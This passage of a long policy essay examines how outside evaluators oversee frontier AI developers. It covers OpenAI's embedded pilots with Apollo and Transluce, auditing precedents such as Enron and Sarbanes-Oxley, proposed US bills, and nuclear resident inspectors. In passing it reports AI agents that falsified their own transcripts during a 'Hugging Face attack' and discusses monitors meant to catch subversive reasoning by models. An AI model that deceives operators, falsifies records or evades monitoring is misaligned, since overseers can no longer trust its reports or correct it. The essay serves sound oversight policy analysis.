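Redaction raises a similar problem with documents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A report could therefore state that a monitor failed but omit the records that prove it, and readers would have to trust Apollo. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Transluce's published terms let OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property and other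 non-public information, and let Transluce report any meaningful effect on its conclusions. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so how much evidence readers see depends largely on how often OpenAI requests cuts.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but a further restriction, which applies regardless of the redaction rules, bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer has commercial reasons for this, since such results could reveal to rivals what it is working on. But if Transluce found that an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack was deceiving its operators, it could not tell the public. The complete, unredacted findings would go instead to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

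That committee is also the final level of appeal for disputes about access or redaction. Transluce raises them first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and it may approach the committee directly if the ordinary route fails. Through this process, directors could learn of a serious danger that OpenAI's managers would rather play down, and they have authority that no outside evaluator has. But the matter stays within OpenAI's own structure, and the public depends on the directors to act.

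### An interview the company will not confirm

Suppose an Apollo evaluator is checking the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. An engineer on the approved list mentions that the monitor for one group of agents was switched off for eleven days in the spring, and that managers knew. The example is invented, but readers can work out what would happen next from Apollo's published terms.

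Apollo, the evaluator, would first look for proof that doesn't depend on the engineer. If the monitoring records OpenAI has provided show an eleven-day gap, Apollo can publish that finding. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the records themselves as confidential, but not to drop the finding because it is embarrassing. The public would then learn that monitoring had failed, perhaps without seeing the proof, but probably not that managers knew, because a log of agent activity does not record what managers were told.

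If the records do not cover those days, the evaluator can request records that do. OpenAI might agree, which would solve the problem. If it refuses, the evaluator has only the engineer's account and must ask for an attestation, which OpenAI declines to give.

The published report might then state that Apollo could not determine whether models had attempted subversion throughout the period, that it had sought an attestation about something an employee said, and that OpenAI had declined to give one. Readers would not learn about the eleven days or the managers. They could not tell whether the engineer had described a scandal, disclosed a trade secret or made a mistake. Apollo may explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but the more precisely it does so, the closer it comes to revealing the engineer's statement, which it cannot publish. The terms do not settle how specific that explanation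 can be.

How much a reader should infer from the refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose 20% of the statements evaluators submit for attestation are both true and damaging, and the company refuses 90% of those. If it also refuses 30% of the harmless or mistaken ones, a refusal raises the chance that the statement was true and damaging from 20% to about 43%. If it refuses only 5% of the harmless or mistaken ones, the chance rises to about 82%. Frequent refusals therefore make each one less informative. An evaluator could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and received, along with any reasons the company gave for refusing.

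OpenAI also learns from the request that somebody talked. If only a dozen approved employees know about the monitor, the company may be able to work out who it was without asking. The engineer could foresee this before the interview and, after OpenAI dismissed METR's contact in October, might decide to say nothing. Apollo would then have no declined attestation to report, and readers would see no sign of interference in the assessment.

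Supporters of the arrangement can answer part of this by pointing out that Apollo is assessing claims, so it can withhold its endorsement without proving that something went wrong. It can report that it was unable to verify the claim about internal use, and that OpenAI's refusal was part of the reason. This puts pressure on a developer that wants to tell regulators or customers that an outsider has confirmed its safety, but little on one that is content to leave the claim unverified.

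### What GovAI and Apollo would change

Charnock and colleagues published their proposals on 21 September, eight weeks before OpenAI announced its pilots. They want embedded assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, controls on those agents, and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend throughout training and use). The pilots address much of this, but on weaker terms.

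| Term | Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Equal to that of staff doing similar risk work or senior alignment researchers | Selected models, records and, for Apollo, approved employees |
| Further requests | Granted unless the developer has a specific reason, which it shares with the evaluator | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests, and Transluce publishes the outcome |
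| Reports | Detailed and public, at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo and a final report from Transluce |
| Redaction | A narrow right to protect sensitive information, with a statement on whether cuts matter | Apollo's terms exclude cuts made only because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce's cover non-public information generally |
| Escalation | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | For Transluce, a company contact, then executives and the board's safety committee |

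The argument for continuous assessment is that developers change their systems quickly. A monitoring flaw that an evaluator finds in January may be gone by March, and a new model or new permissions may have created a worse one. Inspectors in other industries already work this way. American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the national bank regulator keeps staff on site at the largest banks. A permanent team would also know the systems before an accident happened and would not have to negotiate access while the company was trying to contain it.

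Evaluators who stay at a company for years could become too comfortable with their hosts. The paper suggests that colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings, which seems a sensible minimum. Quarterly reports should also help, because they make it harder to leave a problem unresolved. Under the proposal, the developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and report its progress. Otherwise, an evaluator could report the same flaw every quarter and the public might never learn whether the developer had decided to fix it.

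The paper leaves room for compromises that could undo much of this. It discusses exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw and block publication of the findings, leaving only the purpose and dates of the assessment public. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it stop the reports that matter most. The paper's own recommendations favour editorial control for the evaluator and narrow redaction rights. They would also eventually have grave or unresolved problems escalated to a government body, though the paper concedes that this may be difficult to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

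Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts more weight on the form of the question, recommending that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer and report the results publicly. For example, an evaluator could test a company's claim that its monitors would detect subversive reasoning. If the company instead gives a general invitation to look around, it can more easily argue afterwards that an awkward discovery was outside the assessment. The weakness of testing specific claims is that dangers may lie outside them, so Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to range more widely. Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

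### Objections to the pilots

Critics mostly accept that the four pilots are better than nothing, but they complain that OpenAI promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September commitment, and he reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. There is little dispute about the access itself, because Transluce wrote that what it had negotiated was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

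Von Arx's other main objection was that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could search them might find an engineer's warning that never reached a formal report, or learn that staff privately doubted a safety claim the company had made in public. Evaluators would also have less need to find the right person to interview.

OpenAI has some grounds for caution. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the sources evaluators could use, but acknowledge that these mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated company strategy. Employees who know outsiders are reading may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. These are reasons to give evaluators access only to channels about safety, monitoring and incidents, or to let them request searches on particular subjects, but they are weaker reasons to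 refuse access altogether, particularly to evaluators whom the company has already vetted and allowed to see unreleased models.

In reply to its critics, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and that there is a process for obtaining company statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The assessors will see things that no outsider has seen, but OpenAI will still decide what to show them.

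The evaluators defend the pilots as a beginning. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week exercise with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader access. Transluce also says that embedded work cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and that it will continue its public research and incident investigations. It could rely on that outside work if the arrangement at OpenAI disappoints, but it would not have the same access.

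The published terms have already been useful. Apollo had disclosed the rules on approved contacts, so NPR could compare them with Altman's promise two days after OpenAI's announcement. Under the 2025 contract terms, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's permission to mention those rules. Other developers and evaluators can now start their own negotiations from the published terms. A company that offers less will have to explain why, at least to evaluators who have read the terms.

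Publicity does less to stop a developer from ending the relationship. OpenAI has no legal duty to invite any of the four back, and Charnock and colleagues warn that one-off assessments let developers commission reviews when they expect good results. They also point out that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to embarrassment and legal risk while sparing those that refuse.

Transluce's six-week pilot inside OpenAI ends around mid-January, and the details of the larger assessment due to follow are not yet final. Transluce may therefore be writing its conclusions about OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. METR acknowledged a similar influence on its Hugging Face report. If OpenAI cancelled the larger assessment after a harsh report, the public would at least know that a promised assessment had not taken place, but it might see no sign that Transluce had softened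 its report to keep the assessment.

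## The case for a regulated auditing profession

Transluce's position resembles that of financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit and hope to keep the work. Supporters of a regulated AI auditing profession mainly conclude from the history of financial auditing that goodwill is a poor safeguard, because even honest people bias their judgement, often without noticing, when their living depends on it. They want binding rules on independence, accreditation that an auditor can lose, and a separate body that audits the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, described something looser, presenting third-party assessment as a practice for its member firms to use "where appropriate".

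### How financial auditing got its rules

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, and Andersen partners discussed the possibility of the total reaching $100 million a year. Andersen had also taken over internal auditing at Enron, so it was partly checking its own work.

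Carl Bass, who advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions, opposed the treatment of several Enron transactions. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen was earning a million dollars a week from Enron, so it had reason to fear losing the client even without a threat to leave.

At the time, the profession policed itself, mainly by having one firm review another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report the same winter Enron collapsed. In June 2002 WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed an even larger accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month with only three votes against.

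The act bars an audit firm from providing bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, management functions or the design of financial computer systems to a listed company whose accounts it audits. The firm can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. A client can threaten to withdraw a lucrative consulting contract, and an auditor is unlikely to find fault with a system that colleagues designed. Desai raises the same concern about an AI evaluator that helped to design the safety controls it later reviews.

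Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from management. An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disagreements with management. Committee members may not take money from the company apart from their directors' fees. The act also forbids executives and directors to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor to make the accounts misleading. AI evaluators have no comparable protection. The White House accord includes a similar board committee but, as reported, leaves the hiring to the company. A committee that cannot choose or dismiss the auditor is less able to defend the auditor.

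An older American rule makes it harder to drop an auditor quietly. A listed company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements from the previous two years. The departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for frontier developers would cost little and would not require agreement on how to test a model.

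In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced self-policing by auditors with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects completed audits and disciplines firms that fall short. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees. The act also introduced rotation and cooling-off rules for auditors and protected corporate whistleblowers.

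### Did inspection improve audits?

Some of the better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from a diplomatic dispute. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States are supposed to accept inspection by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, but several governments, including China's, kept the inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared audit firms that were open to inspection with those that were not. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the difference. However, countries that block inspectors may differ from the others in ways that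 are hard to measure.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies whose auditors came under the new oversight regime at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is evidence about independence in appearance, since investors can trust an audit more even if it hasn't improved.

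The board's inspection results are less encouraging. In 2020, its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 29% of the audits reviewed. The figure rose to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so the 2024 figure does not mean that four in ten audit opinions were wrong. The figures may also reflect stricter inspectors. But after more than 20 years of inspections, thorough auditing is still not routine.

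Inspection also gives firms a reason to cheat the inspector. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and revised the working papers for them. The overseer is also open to political pressure. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair left at the SEC's request in 2025. The House of Representatives voted that year to abolish the board, but the Senate did not agree. An equivalent body for AI would improve the odds of catching an auditor that was too accommodating, but a government that disliked the body's findings could pressure it in the same way.

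### Five threats to an evaluator's independence

The international code of ethics for accountants identifies five types of threat to independence. An accountant who finds a serious threat must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. All five types also apply to AI evaluators, sometimes in unfamiliar forms.

A self-interest threat arises when the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result, for example because it owns shares in the client or depends on the client's fees. The code requires extra precautions when a listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. Even if a new firm audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, every client would exceed that threshold if the firm had no other clients and earned the same from each, because each would provide almost 17% of its income. METR avoids dependence on fees by refusing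 them, but its need for access also creates a self-interest threat.

Self-review means judging one's own work. Goodfire worked on OpenAI's training, so it would be a poor choice to certify that training later. The threat can also develop gradually. If METR later had to certify the Anthropic monitoring system it tested in March, it would be judging the results of its own advice, although this conflict would be much weaker than if it had built the system.

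An auditor who promotes a client's cause creates an advocacy threat. An evaluator might do this by praising a model at its launch or lobbying alongside its developer. The American accountants' code also lists the opposite problem, an interest adverse to the client. Critics who point to evaluators' ties to effective altruism allege roughly this, and an evaluator that campaigned against a company would find that allegation hard to rebut.

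Accountants use the term "familiarity threat" for the main route to capture. The threat grows with long engagements and personal ties. Frontier AI is a small field in which evaluators and developers' staff have often worked together, and months spent in a developer's offices add to the familiarity. An intimidation threat is closer to coercion. The client might threaten to sue, end the engagement or complain about a particular person, as Enron's managers did about Bass.

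### The design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such a profession. Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a nonprofit think tank working to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could gain work or influence if the plan succeeds. Brundage and his co-authors know the practical problems well, but outsiders should also have a say in the rules.

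Under the paper's proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence the audit justifies.

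AAL-1 reflects current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At this level the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

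The levels would partly protect evaluators from pressure over access. A developer that withheld records could still get a report, but the report should carry a lower grade, which customers and insurers could understand without reading the contract. The levels also make clear how little current audits can establish. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's investigators could not rule out that OpenAI had held something back.

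Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own criteria and could widen the scope if they found something unexpected. METR and Redwood did not have this freedom because they were limited to seven agreed questions. Companies could correct factual errors but should not influence conclusions.

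Equity needs stricter treatment than most financial ties. An evaluator who holds shares in a developer could lose a lot of money by reporting a flaw that delays its next model. Disclosing the shares warns readers but doesn't remove the incentive. American rules therefore forbid financial auditors from owning any shares in a client if they work on the audit or can influence it, and extend the ban to their close family. The same rule would be awkward in AI, because many of the people best able to examine a developer used to work for one and may have received part of their pay in shares. They could sell the shares or audit only other companies, but shares in a rival also create a conflict.

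The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

### Rules evaluators have set for themselves

No such body exists yet, so evaluators have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published September's open letter on embedding, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. METR refuses money from AI companies, a stricter rule than any that financial auditors face, since their clients pay them. Transluce is also unpaid for its OpenAI pilot, but both groups still depend on the developers for computing resources.

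These rules cost the public nothing and took effect without waiting for Congress, but they work only as long as the evaluator is willing to follow them. A nonprofit that lost a major donor could relax its policy, and no inspector would check whether it had followed the policy before. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warned that philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small to support large-scale evaluation. A strict evaluator also cannot stop a developer from hiring a less scrupulous competitor, but binding rules for the whole field could.

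### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write such rules into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create two kinds of outside check, and the largest developers would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
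| Main question | Has the developer followed its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party, without a federal licence | An independent verification organisation with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Conflict rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | The regulator sets rules on conflicts and funding, and must find the verifier independent of the AI industry |
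| First to see the report | The developer | The developer and the regulator, at the same time |

Simultaneous delivery is probably the most useful protection in the bill. A developer could not spend weeks negotiating over structure and tone before the government saw the findings, as OpenAI could with METR. The verifier would have a right to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and would have to describe any material limit on its access. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report with a justification for the redactions, and the regulator could review any that looked too broad. A developer that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

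The licensing rules would also give verifiers a reason to report bad news, which would counter the commercial temptation to be lenient. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk, unless the verifier could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. The rules might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by flagging every conceivable danger, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

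Verifiers' legal immunity would do more to protect them from lawsuits by victims of a disaster than from developers who might intimidate them. They would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. But this immunity would not obviously help a verifier whose client sued over a harsh report before anything had gone wrong.

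The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill's verification rules would not stop it from replacing a critical verifier with a more agreeable one, although the regulator could add a restriction. The bill also bans financial interests in compliance audits but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether several hundred thousand dollars in free computing credits would count. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticised the July bill for lacking truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events, and argued that oversight starts too late without them. The complaint about records makes sense after the Hugging Face inquiry, in which some agents had falsified their own transcripts.

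Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that, as of 4 December, the new version still relied on independent verifiers but set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though he and Trahan are still talking. The current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless it passes within weeks.

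### Does the accounting model fit AI?

Financial auditors have decades of accounting standards to work from, so although two auditors may disagree about the value of an asset, they agree on most of what a balance sheet should contain. AI verifiers would start with far less. The July bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and leaves each licence applicant to propose its own tests. Competent verifiers could apply that definition to the same model and disagree, and the developer would have a strong incentive to hire the one with the easiest tests.

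The systems are also harder to examine. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test is weak evidence. The US standards agency, NIST, has planned a draft standard on AI testing that would avoid prescribing specific methods because they are changing so quickly. Some supporters of private verifiers see the lack of settled methods as a reason to use them. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued for licensing private verifiers rather than just funding government testers because "the tests don't exist yet". Competition might well produce better tests, but if developers choose their own verifiers, it will favour easier tests unless the regulator compares verifiers' results and acts on what it finds.

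Unsettled methods are a much weaker argument against independence rules than against technical standards. Regulators can forbid an auditor to own the developer's shares, or require a public explanation when the developer dismisses the auditor, without knowing how to measure deception in a model. They could impose those rules now and leave technical standards until the methods improve. Accreditation is harder to separate from method, since an accrediting body has to decide what counts as competence.

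The small size of the field also weakens the threat of losing a licence, because the regulator may be unwilling to carry it out. After Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, prosecutors settled a criminal tax-shelter case against KPMG in 2005 for $456 million instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm. With three or four qualified AI verifiers, revoking one licence might leave a developer with nobody to assess it. Fines, restrictions on new work and bans on individual auditors would be easier to use.

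Early accreditation could also hand the market to large assurance firms. They have compliance departments, insurance and experience of satisfying regulators, but the people who know how to find a scheming model may work at a research group with 30 staff. The 15% rule would favour large firms as well, because one AI developer's fees would be a tiny share of their revenue. Experience after Sarbanes-Oxley gives this worry some support. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies. But the firms that left were on average worse than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a client might fail. Small AI evaluators are different, since several are among the most skilled in the field.

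Desai is right that the White House accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the company would expect to do well under these rules. The rules could still be good, but Schellman's interest in them is a reason to ask whether the qualifications would measure skill at testing models or experience of running an assurance business. Desai accepts that the work needs both and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

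Supporters of licensing reply that it would attract new specialists. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, expects engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up verifiers once a market exists. That is plausible, although requiring independence from the industry could exclude some of those engineers. Large firms also have ties to AI companies. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 staff. Under rules as strict as those for financial auditors, each firm would have to choose between that business and auditing its partner.

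The tiers and specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would let a small group qualify for the work it does best. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict rules. That could keep small evaluators in business, but the lead firm would sign the report and decide how much of the specialists' criticism to include. Andersen removed Bass, its own specialist. A regulator could reduce the risk of a lead firm leaving out criticism by requiring subcontractors to send their findings directly to the government, alongside the lead firm's report.

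## The case for government inspectors

Even a licensed verifier works for a client, who can usually hire a different one. Advocates of government inspectors doubt that conflict-of-interest rules can fully fix this, because only the state can make a company admit someone it did not choose. American mine owners, for example, must let federal safety inspectors into every underground mine at least four times a year, and warning a mine about an upcoming inspection is a crime. An owner who dislikes the inspector cannot replace the inspector or threaten to withhold next year's work.

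### What governments can demand today

Nobody has that power over a frontier developer yet, although the EU has part of it.

| Body | Access to models and records | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Only with the developer's consent | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Only with the developer's consent | None of its own |
| EU AI Office, acting for the European Commission | The Commission can demand both | The Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market |

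The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can test a model through an interface or demand the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do either. But the law covers models on the European market, so a prototype that a company uses only in its own Californian laboratory may well be outside its scope. The law also does not provide for officials to be stationed in developers' offices.

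The American position is odder, because officials have kept models off the market even though testing is voluntary. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association, described the US centre in June as the government's "voluntary testing ground", and the White House's pre-release review, set up by executive order, is voluntary too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations. At the government's request, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats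 the administration's later go-ahead for a broad launch as government approval in practice.

The federal government can therefore delay a release, but no AI inspector can enter a laboratory and ask for the training logs. Developers also have trouble knowing what they must show, which gives them a strong reason to please the people who apply the standards. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its approach, and the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticized the standards for judging a model's risk to national security as opaque.

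### The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals

Two proposals in Congress would make checks compulsory. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

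According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

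The draft's main advantage over approval before release is that it covers internal use. Such approval would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors under the SAFE AI Act might have caught the problem, but a company could argue that the benchmark run in which it began was not deployment.

The draft act would be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

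Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (release carried by Targeted News Service). It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would decide whether to approve a model, but independent verification organisations would test it, as under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and a law requiring all of them to accept such monitors. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would place compulsory testing in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, 2025).

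An understaffed tester suits a developer that can release a model without the tester's approval. If approval were required before sale, the developer would lose money whenever staff shortages caused delays, so it would have a reason to lobby for a larger testing budget, but also for quick approval. One official's decision could be worth billions of dollars, and developers would direct at that official most of the pressure they now apply through contracts, access and publication.

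Licensing also faces a scientific difficulty. In its early account of its tests, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for outside evaluations to certify that a system was safe. A licensing official has to approve or refuse a system anyway, and will probably rely on whatever evidence is available, much of which comes from the developer. An inspector can report a broken monitor without having to decide whether the whole system is safe.

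### How resident inspectors work at nuclear plants

For nearly 50 years, American nuclear power plants have had government inspectors who work on site full time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting these resident inspectors in 1978 and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The plant must give the inspectors posted there a rent-free office for their exclusive use. NRC rules give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and met the plant's requirements on security, radiation and personal safety. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors walk through the control room, watch tests of safety equipment, sit in on planning meetings and read the plant's records of faults and repairs.

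NRC resident inspectors may normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. The NRC bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and federal ethics rules restrict gifts. They also have to keep some social distance from plant staff, which is probably hard in a small town where the plant is the main employer. Managers visit to check that residents are still objective, and specialists from elsewhere in the agency carry out separate inspections.

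Resident inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report to a branch chief in a regional office. The agency grades findings by their importance to safety and publishes regular inspection reports. A resident inspector cannot shut down a reactor alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown. An inspector who thinks managers have played down a problem can file a formal dissent inside the agency.

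Unlike OpenAI's pilots, the NRC's standard gives inspectors roughly the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, and the plant cannot withdraw it. Inspectors can also talk informally with staff without clearing it with the plant's management. A walk through an office reveals much less than a walk through a control room, so an AI inspector would need standing permission to search logs, run tests and read technical discussions.

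Inspectors who live beside a hazard can still fail to recognise it, and their agency can fail to act. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. NRC staff had suspected cracks in the reactor's fittings and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision was strongly influenced by a wish to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had come to treat the company's finances as its own concern without anyone bribing or threatening it.

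### Capture in theory

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic explanation of why regulators favour the companies they regulate. A rule may be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each voter only a few cents. The companies therefore organise, offer politicians money and votes, and get rules that suit them, including rules that keep competitors out. Stigler tested this on American limits on truck weights in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers used them and where trucks took less business from the railways, as one would expect if organised interests were setting the limits.

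AI fits Stigler's theory uncomfortably well because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a licensing system would cost them much less, relative to their income, than it would cost a new rival. Schiff wrote that he was glad to see the biggest AI companies "clamoring for regulation". Stigler's theory gives reason to ask what those companies hoped to gain from it.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture too readily. It requires evidence that policy has moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. It also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new agency, from weak capture, where the industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from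 having it. Critics often use evidence of weak capture to argue for abolishing regulation when the sensible response is to repair it.

In the same book, James Kwak described cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook without being offered anything. They may see its staff as people like themselves, admire them, or know them better than they know the people whom regulation protects. Future AI inspectors would be at risk in all three ways, since the field is small and the researchers they inspect would often be better paid and more famous. An inspector might be embarrassed to press a question that a famous scientist has called naive.

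### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. The law lets it delegate some of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who act on the government's behalf. In earlier decades the FAA appointed these employees individually and they answered to it directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

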